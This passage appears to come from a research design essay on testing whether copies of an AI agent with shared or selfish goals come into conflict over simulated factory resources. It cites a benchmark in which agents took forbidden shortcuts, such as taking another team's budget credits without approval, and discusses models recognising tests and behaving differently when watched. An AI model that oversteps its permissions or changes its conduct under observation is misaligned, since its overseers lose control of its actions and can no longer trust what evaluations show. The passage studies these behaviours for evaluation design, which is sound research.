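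Repeating all four conditions with the channel closed would take another 248 episodes. Detecting a rise from 10 to only 20 per cent would take about 200 episodes per condition. Testing whether unequal equipment raises conflict more under one goal than the other would take roughly twice as many episodes per condition as comparing two conditions, because the result combines the uncertainty in four rates instead of two.

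Each episode counts as one observation, however many days it lasts, because what a copy does on day 40 depends on what happened on day 39. The episodes also need to differ from one another. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) found little variability between instances of the same model. If every episode started identically and the copies always responded the same way, 62 episodes would provide no more information than one. Varying the starting stocks and site names would help.

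Observing no fights in 62 episodes doesn't prove that such pairs never fight. If they fought in 5 per cent of episodes on average, there would still be about a 4 in 100 chance of seeing no fights in 62 episodes. Gan recommends reporting a confidence interval, which shows the range of plausible rates of fighting.

### An existing test that varies conditions systematically

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether single AI agents take forbidden shortcuts to finish a task. Its seven tasks are based on ordinary computer work. In one, the agent has to deal with a budget shortfall before the shortfall slows down a cloud service. The agent can follow the official route, which is to scale services down and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without approval.

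Each task has eight variants, built so that comparing a matched pair isolates one factor. Ten models attempted every variant of every task three times, a total of 1,680 attempts. They took the shortcut in 86 attempts (5.1 per cent).

| Change | Effect on the rate of shortcuts, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Block the official route | +15.7 |
| Permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| State the rule vaguely | +4.8 |
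| Make a permitted shortcut useless for the task | −7.6 |
| Raise the stakes | No comparable rise |

Agents took the shortcut less often when it became useless, which suggests that they took it partly because it helped. The panel test could include a similar control in which seized panels are worthless to everyone. If copies with own-results goals kept seizing them, a desire for panels could not explain it. Because blocking a route had a large effect, another variant could make drone deliveries fail, so that the factory copy has to choose between guarding itself and seizing the arms plant.

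Models varied widely around the average. Two Gemini models took 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none, so a panel test on one model would reveal little about others. The agents in the benchmark also don't interact, so its results are not evidence about whether copies fight.

### What can go wrong

A prompt that hints at rivalry can create the conflict that researchers want to measure. In Margolin's market, the model went along with 5 per cent of the other bank's plainly worded requests. This rose to 33 per cent when the other bank added that both would lose money and that it was relying on the model to prevent this.

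Single words can matter as much. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that three models cooperated in nearly every round of a Prisoner's Dilemma when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but in only 36 to 52 per cent of rounds when the names were "Circle" and "Square". Words such as "arms" and "raiders" could have similar effects, so some episodes should use neutral names. A useful precaution, described in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), is to give groups arbitrary names and reshuffle them for every run. If conflict changes with the names while the payoffs stay the same, the wording is responsible for part of the conflict.

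Neutral names may also make the task harder to understand, so each copy should first solve the problem of running its site alone. If the factory copy cannot work out that it should spend half its day on drones, a difference in method may be a mistake.

**Personalities.** In Payne's nuclear simulation, the two leaders had different personalities as well as different weapons. Even a small cue can affect a model's work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) told models that they were either "world-class" or "skilled" at a writing task, and judges preferred the writing from the "world-class" prompt in 61 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. The two copies should therefore have identical prompts apart from their production figures. Researchers can test whether a description affects the copies' conduct by moving it to the other site and checking whether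 the conduct moves with it.

**Recognising the test.** A simulated panel factory is easy to recognise as a test. Copies might behave well because they expect to be watched, or attack because they know that no real factory is at stake. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like about 76 to 89 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

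Models may also recognise a test without saying so, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge, having found only 11 clear mentions of being tested in 1,680 transcripts. The effect of recognition on behaviour is uncertain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Researchers could present the same payoffs as routine work, such as two data centres sharing equipment, and check whether the conflict rate changes.

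Sinishaw and colleagues found that copies of an AI agent tend to duplicate each other when they need to differ. This tendency would lower D in the panel test and hide an effect of resources. A warning sign would be copies that keep identical schedules at unequal sites, even though each copy solved its own site's problem correctly.

Games between copies also cannot show whether the copies are responding to each other or following a habit. Huynh and colleagues therefore paired models with simple programs. The models played perfectly in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those the best choice was the equal share they usually contributed anyway. In the panel test, a program could run the arms site and never send drones. The factory copy should then go back to making its own drones. If it keeps making only panels and losing them to the raiders, its specialisation was a habit.

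**A model may not act on its stated goal**, so asking a copy about its goal is not enough. Huynh and colleagues included games with no risk of catastrophe, where contributing could not benefit anyone. When the prompt said that only the model's own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 cut its average contribution in these games from 18 units out of 40 to almost zero, but Grok 4.20 still contributed about 37. Several models could also identify which strategy had the higher payoff at a given level of risk, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk.

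The simulation can instead offer each copy trades such as giving up 20 of its panels so that the other site gains 21. A copy with the shared-outcome goal should accept, and one with the own-results goal should refuse. If both groups respond alike, the instructions have failed to produce different goals. In a separate set of episodes, the researchers can swap the copies' sites on day 51 without warning and offer the same trades before and after. This would show whether a change of equipment alters what a copy appears to want as well as its methods.

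### What the results would mean

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it | Would settle nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources change methods | With the shared-outcome goal, D is larger when equipment is unequal, and each copy changes its schedule when the sites are exchanged | D is about the same with equal and unequal equipment, although the copies can solve the solo problem and respond to scripted partners | The copies cannot solve the solo problem |
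| The final goal stays the same while methods change | After the exchange, the copies change their schedules but make the same choices about trades | After the exchange, copies that used to accept trades that raise the total begin to refuse them | Copies make the same choices about trades under both instructions |
| Different methods produce conflict | With the shared-outcome goal and identical sites, pairs with different assigned schedules fight more than pairs with the same schedule | Pairs with different schedules fight no more than pairs with the same schedule, while pairs with own-results goals do fight | No pair fights under either instruction |
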